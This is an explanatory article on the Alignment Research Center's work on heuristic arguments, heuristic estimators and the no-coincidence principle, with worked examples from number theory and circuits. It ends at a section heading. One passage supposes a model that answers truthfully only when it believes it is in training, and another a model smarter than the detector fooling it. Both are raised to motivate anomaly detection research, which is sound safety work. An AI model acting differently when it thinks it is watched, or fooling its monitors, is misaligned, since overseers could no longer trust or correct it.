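# Heuristic arguments for neural networks: the Alignment Research Center's attempt to formalize explanations of model behavior

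## What is a heuristic argument, and why would anyone want one for a neural network?

A heuristic argument is reasoning that deduces an estimate from the structure of a computation. The person making it assumes that the computation has no structure beyond what they have described, and anyone can overturn the argument by pointing out structure they missed. Mathematicians use such arguments to judge what is probably true long before they can prove it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants to make them precise enough for a computer to read and use, and then produce them for neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. ARC works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Nobody can prove much about how a large network will behave, and tests miss behavior that is too rare to show up in them. Paul Christiano,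 who founded ARC in 2021, thinks heuristic arguments could cover some of what proofs and tests miss.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many of them, and as of September 2026 nobody had proved it. Mathematicians nevertheless have a good formula for how many there should be below any number N. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use the reasoning behind this formula as their first example of what they want to formalize.

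The prime number theorem puts the chance that a random whole number x up to N is prime at roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance for x + 2 is the same. Nobody can calculate how often both are prime. If we know nothing about how the two events are related, the obvious guess is to multiply the two chances, which gives 1/(ln N)² and so about N/(ln N)² pairs. The multiplication is the only step without a proof. It relies on what Christiano and his co-authors call the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as uncorrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

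For N = 10 billion, this first guess is about 18.9 million pairs. The true count is 27,412,679, so the guess is almost a third too low. A number is prime when no smaller prime divides it, so we can look for correlations one prime at a time. If x is odd, then x + 2 is also odd, so 2 divides neither number half of the time. Under independence this would happen only a quarter of the time, so correcting for 2 doubles the estimate. The odd primes lower it. An odd prime p can never divide both x and x + 2, so it divides neither with frequency 1 − 2/p, slightly less than the (1 − 1/p)² expected under independence. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4 for p = 3 and by 15/16 for p = 5, and the factors approach 1 as p grows. Together, the corrections raise the estimate by about 32%.

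One more repair has nothing to do with correlation. Small numbers are prime more often than large ones, so the density ought to vary along the range instead of taking its value at N throughout. The result is the estimate that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published in 1923:

$$\text{twin prime pairs up to } N \;\approx\; 2C_2\int_2^N \frac{dt}{(\ln t)^2}, \qquad C_2=\prod_{p>2}\frac{p(p-2)}{(p-1)^2}\approx 0.6602$$

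The reference page *Twin Primes* compares this formula's estimates with actual counts. The formula estimates 27,411,417 twin prime pairs below 10 billion, which is off by 1,262, or about one part in 22,000.

Mathematicians have proved much less than the heuristic argument predicts. The best theorems so far show only that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Yitang Zhang lowered that distance to 70 million in 2013, and others soon lowered it to 246, where it stayed for twelve years. Between 31 August and 3 September 2026 it fell to 240, 212 and then 186, with the last two steps made by AI systems from Axiom Math and OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026). Even a proof that reached 2 would show only that there are infinitely many such pairs. It would not necessarily give the number of pairs below 10 billion, which the heuristic argument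 predicts correctly to four digits.

The same method can also go badly wrong. The presumption of independence again gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² for the number of pairs (x, x + 1) up to N that are both prime, which grows without limit. But one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues use this case to separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the first estimate is about one twin prime pair and the true number is four, which is high but could plausibly be chance. The other is the possibility that someone will notice a relation that changes the whole estimate. A heuristic argument can quantify the first kind but not the second, which is how it could assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of neighboring primes.

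### Proof, sampling and heuristic argument

A proof assumes nothing beyond its axioms, and it settles the question. But people may not find one. A program that checks proofs can return "true" or "false" once it receives a valid proof. Until then it returns nothing useful, even if the evidence strongly favors one answer.

Sampling, also called Monte Carlo, means running the computation on random inputs and averaging the results. For twin primes, this means picking random numbers up to N and testing each pair. This assumes that the untested numbers behave like the tested ones, which is usually safe because the choice is random. Sampling's great advantage is that it requires no insight into the computation. However, it doesn't explain why the average is what it is, and it performs poorly when the thing being measured is rare.

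A heuristic argument always gives an answer, even before anyone has thought hard, and more thought can improve it. But the answer can be wrong if the argument overlooks some structure. A heuristic argument is usually far easier to find than a proof because it has to account only for the correlations someone has noticed, while a proof also has to rule out all the others. Christiano and colleagues looked at a random selection from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than three quarters of them. They warn against relying on this figure because they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

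Number theory is friendly ground for this kind of thing. A case closer to AI, also from their paper, concerns SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Is there a 256-bit input that it turns into all zeros? Nobody knows how to prove the answer, and a search through the inputs would never finish. But suppose we treat the inputs to each small operation inside the function as independent. Then every output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of giving all zeros, and there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs to try. The chance that at least one succeeds is

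$$1-\left(1-2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}}\approx 1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 63\%.$$

Here the argument follows a program through its steps. A neural network is also a program, though a much stranger one.

### Networks, averages and rare events

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as an encoded image or piece of text, into another list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The multipliers in those sums are the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. The numbers the layers compute are called activations and change with the input. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. Because no person chooses the weights, the trained network doesn't come with an explanation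 of how it works.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives the example of testing OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 on math problems generated at random from a simple recipe. Anyone can measure how often the model gets them right, but nobody can deduce that rate from its weights the way a physicist might deduce how fast a gas spreads through a room.

The success rate in this example is an expected value, the average output over a distribution of inputs. If M(x) is the network's output on input x and D is the distribution of inputs, the expected value is 𝔼[M(x)] with x drawn from D. Many questions about a network fit this form. For example, if M(x) is 1 when an answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, the expected value is the error rate. Running the network on the average input can't give us the expected value. If a single unit that replaces negative numbers with zero receives +1 or −1 with equal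 probability, its average input is 0, and its output on 0 is 0, but its average output is 1/2. A large network has a vast number of such units feeding into one another.

So people sample. Suppose the output has variance σ², the usual measure of spread. Adding up N independent samples gives a sum with variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². The expected squared error of the average is therefore

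$$\frac{N\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The formula for sampling's typical error, σ/√N, doesn't include the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, which makes sampling hard to beat. But the error shrinks slowly, so making an estimate ten times more accurate requires a hundred times as many samples.

Sampling becomes impractical for rare events. Suppose a network does something dangerous on one input in a billion, and its developer tests a million random inputs. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, the developer would see no dangerous outputs and estimate the rate at zero. An event with small probability p has a variance of about p, so the typical error with N samples is about √(p/N). Here that is about 3 in 100 million, some thirty times the rate itself. A clean test also doesn't rule out much higher rates. If the true rate were three in a million, three thousand times higher,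 the developer would still see no dangerous outputs about one time in twenty. Estimating the rate to within about 10% would take around 100 billion samples, while a service that handled a billion requests a day would produce the dangerous output about once a day.

### What ARC would do with explanations

ARC first wants to estimate such rates without waiting for the event to happen, a task it calls low probability estimation. *Competing with sampling* sketches how this could fit into training. Developers would build a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They would then search for the kinds of inputs most likely to lead to catastrophe, while training the model to make catastrophe less likely on those inputs. The sketch has at least two problems, which the post acknowledges. A model smarter than the detector might fool it. Even with a perfect detector, training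 needs the probability of catastrophe at every step, and estimating that by sampling takes too much compute when catastrophes are rare. ARC's recent work is mostly about the second problem.

Knowing a model's structure can make such a small probability much easier to estimate. In the post's example, the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and examining the model shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough for a rough estimate of the three conditions separately. If the conditions are not in fact independent, as with neighboring primes, the estimate can be badly wrong. A hidden feature of the model that triggers all three together could make the true chance as high as one in a million, a trillion times the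 estimate.

ARC therefore needs an explanation as well as a default assumption. An explanation here is a formal description of the structure in a computation, including any correlations that matter. An algorithm called the heuristic estimator would take the explanation as input and return a number. People don't have to read the explanation, and perhaps couldn't, since ARC allows it to be as large as the network. Most research on the inner workings of neural networks aims for a partial account that a human can follow, whereas ARC gives up human readability in the hope of getting a complete account.

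The second use is to notice when a model does the usual thing for an unusual reason. Christiano raises the possibility of a model that answers truthfully only when it believes it is in training. Its answers in training are accurate, so averaging over them would not reveal a problem. A good explanation of why they are accurate would have to include the model's belief that it is in training, and so would show that the accuracy could vanish if that belief changed. ARC also hopes to check individual inputs this way, flagging an input when the output looks good but was produced differently than in training. It calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

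The success of heuristic arguments about primes doesn't show that we can find similar arguments for large neural networks. The arguments about primes are a few lines long, and people worked them out themselves. An explanation of a large network might run to billions of numbers, and an algorithm would have to find it at a cost developers would pay. Christiano himself puts the odds that this is feasible below 50%.

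### ARC's history

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop the now standard method of training models on human feedback. He announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on 27 April 2021 in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021). From the start, its theory group worked mainly on paper. ARC says it drops an algorithm as soon as it can think of a plausible way the algorithm would eventually fail, often before anyone has implemented it. This lets a few people consider many ideas quickly, but ARC concedes that it can also miss methods that would work because of some helpful structure in real models.

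The 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu turned ARC toward heuristic arguments. It listed properties that a good estimator should have and left finding one as an open problem. At the time, ARC also housed a separate group called ARC Evals, run by Beth Barnes, which tested frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities. That group became an independent nonprofit in December 2023 and is now called METR. METR's page *Paul Christiano* confirms that it began at ARC.

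In 2025 the theorists who remained took up a more concrete goal, to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. They call the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. ARC can measure its progress against this goal, which it couldn't do with a list of desirable properties.

Christiano had by then joined the US government as technical lead at the AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice president of research, and said that ARC's research would be his main focus for the next six months. He kept advising the government one day a week. In September he also joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls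 OpenAI. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the appointment was not an endorsement of the company's safety practices. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview that appeared on 16 November, the host still introduced him as ARC's head, and ARC lists him as one of its five full-time researchers.

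## How does a heuristic estimator turn an argument into a number?

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues modeled the heuristic estimator on a proof checker, which judges the proof it is given rather than searching for one. The estimator, G, takes a formal expression Y that defines a number, along with an argument π, and returns G(Y | π), its estimate of Y given π. Y has a single true value, but calculating it might take far too long. The estimate is a best guess based on the information in π, so the quality of π limits the quality of the estimate.

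G has to return an estimate even when it is given no arguments, and it has to accept several arguments at once. If Alice has a reason to think a quantity is large and Bob has a reason to think it is small, the estimate should reflect both reasons. Combining arguments has turned out to be most of the difficulty in designing G.

The starting point is the presumption of independence. For any two quantities X and Y that depend on random inputs,

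$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where the covariance Cov(X, Y) measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. Until an argument gives a reason for a covariance, G sets it to zero, which leaves the default 𝔼[XY] = 𝔼[X]𝔼[Y].

### A circuit that uses one input twice

An arithmetic circuit is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. One of the examples in the 2022 paper has two inputs, z₁ and z₂. They vary independently, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The circuit computes two sums and multiplies them:

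$$u=z_1+z_2,\qquad v=1+z_2,\qquad \text{output}=u\times v.$$

The crudest method for estimating the average output, mean propagation, goes through the circuit one step at a time and keeps only an average for each quantity. The average of u is 0 + 0 = 0, and the average of v is 1 + 0 = 1. The method treats u and v as independent, so it multiplies their averages and estimates 0 × 1 = 0.

Mean propagation handles the additions correctly, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. It makes its mistake in the multiplication, where it treats u and v as unrelated. Both contain z₂, so they tend to be high together and low together. Mean propagation would also estimate the average of z₂ × z₂ as 0, when the true average is 1.

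Covariance propagation keeps track of covariances as well as averages. In this circuit, the one that matters starts with the reused input and passes through both sums:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Cov}(z_2,z_2)&=1\\ \mathrm{Cov}(v,z_2)&=\mathrm{Cov}(1,z_2)+\mathrm{Cov}(z_2,z_2)=0+1=1\\ \mathrm{Cov}(v,u)&=\mathrm{Cov}(v,z_1)+\mathrm{Cov}(v,z_2)=0+1=1\end{aligned}$$

The estimate for the output becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. We can check it by multiplying out the brackets, which gives z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂². The first three terms average 0 and the last averages 1, so the exact answer is also 1.

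The argument enters in a version of this method that needs less computation. A circuit with n steps has about n² covariances, which is a lot to calculate when n is large. So Christiano and colleagues let the argument π be a list of pairs to track, and the program sets every other covariance to zero. Here the list needs three pairs: z₂ with itself, v with z₂, and v with u. With all three, the estimate is 1. The program uses them in a chain, so if any one is missing, the estimate returns to 0. The argument only lists which pairs to track. It makes no assertions and contains no numbers, and the program does the calculation. Merging Alice's argument with Bob's is easy because the program can join their lists.

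The same mistake happens in Boolean circuits, where every quantity is 0 or 1 and the steps are operations such as AND and OR. In the paper's three-input example, treating every step as independent gives a 30/64 chance that the output is 1, but the true chance is 1/4. The estimate is wrong because it doesn't account for an input that two of the steps share.

Three or more quantities can be related in ways that no pair of them shows, so looking at pairs is not always enough. Covariance propagation fills this gap by assuming that all the quantities are jointly normal. Statistics called cumulants can capture these relationships better, and ARC returned to them for random networks in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

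### Six properties, and the candidates that fail them

A method that works on one small circuit might be nonsense elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore listed six properties that they would want from any estimator, here with π standing for all the arguments it has received:

- If an expression is just a written-out number c, then G(c | π) = c.
- Estimates add up: G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π) for any constants a and b. This is linearity.
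- Anyone who can prove that Y is at least 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at 0 or above, whatever other arguments G receives. This is respect for proofs.
- An irrelevant argument doesn't change the estimate.
- Neither does repeating the arguments or putting them in a different order.
- If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y are related, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π)G(Y | π).

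According to the paper, no estimator was known to have all six of these properties, although each seems modest and an ordinary expected value automatically has the first two.

One simple estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. It respects proofs by construction. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. A sensible guess for the product AB is 1/4, but the midpoint estimator returns 1/2, because all anyone can prove is that AB lies between 0 and 1. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four estimates add up to 2, even though the four products always add up to 1. So the estimator violates both linearity and the presumption of independence.

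Covariance propagation with a list of pairs does much better. It has every property except respect for proofs, and the way it fails there is instructive. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The list includes the covariance of X with Y and that of Y with Z, which are both 0.9, but leaves out that of X with Z. The method sets the missing covariance to zero and estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-2Y+Z)^2\big]\approx 1+4+1-4(0.9)-4(0.9)+2(0)=-1.2.$$

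If X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, they must also be correlated with each other, so the missing covariance between X and Z can't be zero. Setting it to zero would imply that some squared quantity has a negative average, which is impossible.

Replacing every such negative estimate with 0 would violate linearity, which requires the estimate for the square to equal the sum of the estimates for its parts, still −1.2. It would also discard the information in the covariances, and an average square of exactly 0 would mean that X − 2Y + Z never varies. A better fix is to set the missing covariance between X and Z to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which assumes that they are linked only through Y. The estimate is then 0.42, which is reasonable. For covariances, this kind of fix takes only a moderate amount of extra computation. The same problem arises with relations among more than two quantities,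 but Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix for those that avoided an exponential slowdown.

Another approach is to build an estimator from the properties it should have. Eric Neyman did this for Boolean circuits in his 2024 doctoral thesis. His algorithm lists every constraint that linearity and respect for proofs place on the estimates, then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find numbers that satisfy them all. The resulting estimates have both properties, but many sets of numbers can satisfy the constraints without being good estimates. In particular, an argument that contains no useful information can change the algorithm's estimates, which violates the fourth property.

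The list doesn't require that more arguments bring the estimate closer to the truth, because no estimator could guarantee this. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has doubled the error. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed, so the choice of π is important even if G is flawless.

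### What the 2022 paper leaves undefined

Christiano and colleagues label two of the six properties informal. They have not yet defined when an argument is irrelevant, or what counts as a reason to think that two quantities are related. They also have no definition of a spurious argument, even though they want an estimator that accepts good arguments and rejects spurious ones.

The Alignment Research Center proposed testing estimators, instead of defining them, on cases where a large revision would astonish experts, such as the estimated number of twin primes. Given a formal version of the usual argument, an estimator should come close to the usual answer and stay there even if an adversary adds misleading arguments. How close depends on the case. For the chance that some input makes SHA-256 return all zeros, anyone can find arguments that shift the estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but an argument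 that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be major news in cryptography. An estimator could pass any fixed set of such tests by having the answers built in, so the Center planned to keep a large private set of examples.

This is a reasonable way to make progress without a definition, but the tests can only include cases where people already trust their intuition. Nobody has such intuitions about a large neural network, so we wouldn't learn much from the tests about the use that ARC cares about most.

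Another gap in the paper's definition of a heuristic estimator is that it admits sampling, which explains nothing. Banning randomness wouldn't exclude sampling, because a program could choose its inputs with a fixed formula whose results look random. Christiano and colleagues distinguish sampling, which is inductive, from the deductive estimators they want, but they say they can't formalize the distinction. If an argument shows that one term in a huge sum is 1 larger than expected, a deductive estimator raises its estimate of the sum by 1, while an inductive one might raise it by far more because the other terms are probably larger too.

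### Errors that the estimator can't predict

Some of these properties were undefined and the others were too weak to single out a good estimator, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proposed a further one in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024): an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. ARC had done most of this work in 2023, according to its *Research update*.

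In ARC's running example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any digits are calculated, the best guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of Y is 90. The sixth digit for √101 is 5, and an argument that shows this should raise the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y.

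Now suppose G has seen none of the digits, and we ask it to estimate its own future estimate, the one it will return after seeing the digit for √101. The answer should be 90. If it were 91, then G would already have grounds for a higher estimate and should have returned 91 in the first place. A person who reasons correctly with probabilities is in the same position and can't foresee which way new evidence will move them. In its simplest form the principle is

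$$G\big(Y-G(Y\mid\pi)\;\big|\;\pi\big)=0.$$

That is, when G uses the same argument to estimate the error in its own estimate, it should get zero. The equation isn't trivial, because G(Y | π) is the output of a program, and G may not estimate the result of a calculation correctly without an argument that carries it out. For example, G's estimate of 2 × 2 need not be 4 unless an argument does the multiplication.

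Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also tried two stronger versions. Iterated estimation covers the case of the square roots, where G estimates what it will conclude from a larger set of arguments Π while it has only a smaller set Π′ taken from Π:

$$G\big(G(Y\mid\Pi)\;\big|\;\Pi'\big)=G(Y\mid\Pi').$$

The name comes from the law of iterated expectations, the corresponding theorem in probability theory. The other version, error orthogonality, requires that the error in estimating Y be unrelated to the estimate of any other quantity X:

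$$G\big((Y-G(Y\mid\Pi))\cdot G(X\mid\Pi_1)\;\big|\;\Pi_2\big)=0\quad\text{whenever }\Pi_1,\Pi_2\subseteq\Pi.$$

To see why the last condition matters, let X be the digit for √101, and suppose G has used that digit to estimate X but not Y. The estimate of Y is then too low by 4.5 on average when the digit is 9, and too high by the same amount when it is 0. Anyone who knew the estimate of X could use it to correct the estimate of Y. Once Π includes the argument about √101, this correction is no longer possible.

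Both versions are appealing, but neither helps much in finding G. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by hard-coding G to recognize expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return G(Y | Π′). Nobody knows whether also requiring linearity and respect for proofs would rule out this trick. The equations don't help with easy cases either. Even the simplest one contains the complete code of G, so a researcher who hasn't yet written that code can't use it to work out what G should return for a small circuit.

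### Estimation as projection

To get rid of the nested G's, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues replaced the outer one with an ordinary average. They choose a distribution D of expressions similar to Y and require the estimator's errors over that distribution to be uncorrelated with some predictor X, which is a quantity that is easy to calculate and might help in estimating Y. If f(Y) is the estimate, the condition is

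$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim D}\big[(Y-f(Y))\,X\big]=0.$$

They call this accuracy with respect to X. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables, and an estimator uses only c₂ and returns 3c₂. Its error, 2c₁, averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate, so the estimator is accurate with respect to c₂. It isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2. Anyone who knew c₁ could improve the estimate by adding 2c₁.

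Geometrically, a random quantity can be pictured as an arrow whose squared length is the average of the quantity's square. Two arrows are perpendicular when the average of their product is zero. The best estimate of Y from some body of information is then the projection of Y onto it, which is the closest point to Y that the information allows. The remaining error is perpendicular to everything known, so it can't be predicted from that information. In the example, Y has a squared length of 13. Its projection onto the direction of c₂ has a squared length of 9, and the error accounts for the other 4.

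It also suggests a way to merge several arguments that each lead to an estimate. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the estimates with the smallest average squared error, which is the projection of Y onto all of them at once. But regression requires the correlations between the estimates, which can be extremely hard to calculate.

Merging two heuristic arguments into one estimate can be computationally hard. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues show this for the average product of n jointly normal quantities. A theorem from 1918 gives this average as a sum over all the ways to divide the n quantities into pairs. There are 3 such pairings for four quantities and 654,729,075 for twenty. An argument can consist of a compact description of a large set of pairings and the sum of their terms. Merging two such arguments by regression requires counting the pairings they share. The researchers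 prove that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof covers only weighted sums of the two estimates, but they conjecture that no fast method would be accurate. Sampling pairings gives an approximate merge, but the running time can grow exponentially when the two arguments overlap almost completely.

Their other test case is more damaging, I think because it is so much simpler.

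 The permanent of a table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For large tables nobody knows a fast way to calculate it. Different presumptions of independence lead to different estimates. One that respects only the rows gives 10.5 for this table, one that respects only the columns gives 12, and one that respects neither gives 12.5. The natural way to merge them is to start with the crudest estimate and apply both corrections, which gives

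$$12.5\times\frac{10.5}{12.5}\times\frac{12}{12.5}=10.08.$$

This merge does not meet the accuracy condition. Regression does, but it can return a negative permanent for a table with no negative entries, such as a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight zeros. The authors found no principled way to meet the condition and avoid such negative estimates. They also disliked having to choose the distribution D, since a general estimator ought to work without one. So they rejected accuracy, and wrote that they had no other satisfactory version of the principle.

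These results count against the criterion more than against heuristic estimation itself, because in the permanent example the merge that most people would find reasonable fails the test. Still, after two papers ARC had neither an estimator nor an agreed standard for recognizing one.

Deduction-projection estimators, which Gabriel Wu developed in work with ARC, use projection as a step in the calculation rather than as a test of the result. The estimator carries a simple description of the possible values through a computation. At each step, it first works out exactly what the operation does to that description (deduction). The result is usually more complicated, so the estimator then replaces it with the closest description of the simple kind (projection). Covariance propagation fits this pattern, with normal distributions as the simple kind.

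Repeated squaring shows where the errors come from. Start with a standard normal input z and square it three times, keeping only a mean and a variance after each step:

| Quantity | Estimated mean | True mean | Estimated variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z⁴ | 3 | 3 | 16 | 96 |
| z⁸ | 25 | 105 | not needed | not needed |

After the first squaring, the mean and variance are both right, but the projection has replaced z², which is never negative, with a normal distribution that is negative about 24% of the time. The second squaring still gives the correct mean, because that depends only on the mean and variance of z². The variance of the result also depends on the shape that the projection discarded, so the estimate is only one sixth of the true value. The third squaring uses that variance to compute the mean, so the mean is now wrong too. All of the error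 comes from the projections, since every deduction was exact. A richer family of descriptions would lose less information but take more computation to track. When the argument is a list of pairs, as in the circuit, it determines which covariances the estimator keeps.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Wu and others at ARC, 2026) reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several problems. These include estimating random permanents and counting the solutions to random logic puzzles, which are close relatives of the problems that had blocked accurate merging two years earlier. The earlier hardness proof doesn't rule out these methods, because it concerns exact answers in the worst case and they only have to match sampling on random cases.

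### Where the search stands

Nobody has found a general estimator with the six properties proposed in 2022. The 2024 paper ended by turning toward models of a network's activations, and in 2025 ARC reorganized its work around outperforming sampling. Eric Neyman (2025), in *ARC progress update*, called the progress that followed the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. David Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, described problems in ARC's plans that, as far as he knew, it had no way to solve. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left skeptical of its agenda. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that his account predates much of the newer work.

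A later version of G appears in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, where a researcher who had returned to ARC described a family of estimators, written G_m(X | π), in which m is the amount of computation available. For a quantity chosen at random, π can be empty, and the estimate should improve as m grows. For a trained network, π has to describe the structure that training produced. The hope is that for a network with a trillion parameters, a single explanation of about the same size would let G_m estimate the answers to typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice, roughly as long as the question.

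## Why expect every surprising behavior to have an explanation?

ARC hopes that a trillion-parameter network has an explanation about as large as the network itself. This hope rests on the belief that very unlikely things do not happen in mathematics without a reason. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, and takes both the name and the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asked why mathematicians are so sure of some unproved statements. One example is that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would by chance. Nobody can even rule out that the digits of π are all 0s and 1s from some point on. Gowers still believes that π is normal, because any bias in the digits would have a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would have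 a visible effect within the first million digits. People have calculated 62.8 trillion digits and found no sign of bias. His argument relies on a more general belief that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has some reason behind it.

A number that looks like such a coincidence is

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262{,}537{,}412{,}640{,}768{,}743.99999999999925\ldots$$

An arbitrary number has roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling this close to a whole number. Number theory explains why this one does. It is the sum of a series that begins with the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

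ARC applies the same thinking to neural networks. It has default estimates of what a network with random weights will do, and a trained network's behavior can be many standard deviations away from them. ARC compares this to a finite number of twin primes, which would also contradict a simple heuristic estimate. It holds that some structure must be responsible in both cases. ARC accepts that heuristic arguments sometimes fail, but claims that a better argument can always account for the failure.

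### A version precise enough to be false

It is hard to argue about whether reasons always exist without defining "reason". ARC worked out a formal version of the claim in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit only shuffles the possible bit strings. A reversible circuit C on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

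There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros. If C shuffles strings at random, each of them has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an output with the same ending, and the chance that none does is

$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^{n}}.$$

For n = 20, this probability is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. Neyman's suggested recipe for a random circuit of that size uses 400 layers of 20 gates and can produce fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ different circuits, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to have P by luck. But some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and it's easy to see from the wiring why it has the property.

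The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C and a string π and meets two conditions:

- For every reversible circuit C with property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no π for which V(C, π) = 1.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, so V can't try all 2²ⁿ inputs and π can't list the results. A single V must work for circuits of every size. The first condition applies to every circuit with P, so it rules out circuits that have P for no reason. The second condition prevents V from simply accepting everything, because for almost all random circuits V must reject every π, however clever.

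The requirement is only 99% because probably no V could reject every circuit without P. Given any logical formula, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone when its first n bits satisfy the formula and flips them otherwise. This circuit has P exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. If V rejected every circuit without P, it would therefore give us a short, checkable proof for every formula that has no solution. Such proofs always exist only if NP = coNP, which Neyman, like most complexity theorists, thinks is false.

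At 99%, V no longer has to determine whether P is true, only to detect structure that could make it true, so π is more like a heuristic argument than a proof in this respect. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits untouched and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs can then violate P, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that do have P, and since it may have no way to tell them from the rest, it will probably accept some that don't. The 99% requirement allows this because hardly any random circuit leaves a third of its bits unchanged.

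Neyman's team reached this version after discarding simpler ones. In one, the surprising property was that a circuit with a single output bit always returned 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit return the same bit on nearly every input, so V could have passed by trying a few inputs, without any explanation. According to the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a version about graphs with far more triangles than expected was true, but for reasons too simple to be informative.

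### What anyone has established so far

By December 2026 nobody had published a proof or a refutation, and either would be hard to find. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit has P by luck. A commenter on the post pointed out a difficulty with refuting it: anyone who exhibits a family of circuits and proves that they all have P has also supplied an explanation, in the proof itself. A refutation would therefore have to show that every possible V misses some circuit, without exhibiting circuits that provably have P.

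ARC looked at small circuits with P, and the reason they had P was obvious. But small circuits have little room for anything subtle, so I think this is only weak evidence for the conjecture. Neyman also reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

A partial result in *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, given one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Someone who finds the stronger versions implausible therefore has to doubt either the assumption or the original conjecture.

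### Which random networks behave randomly?

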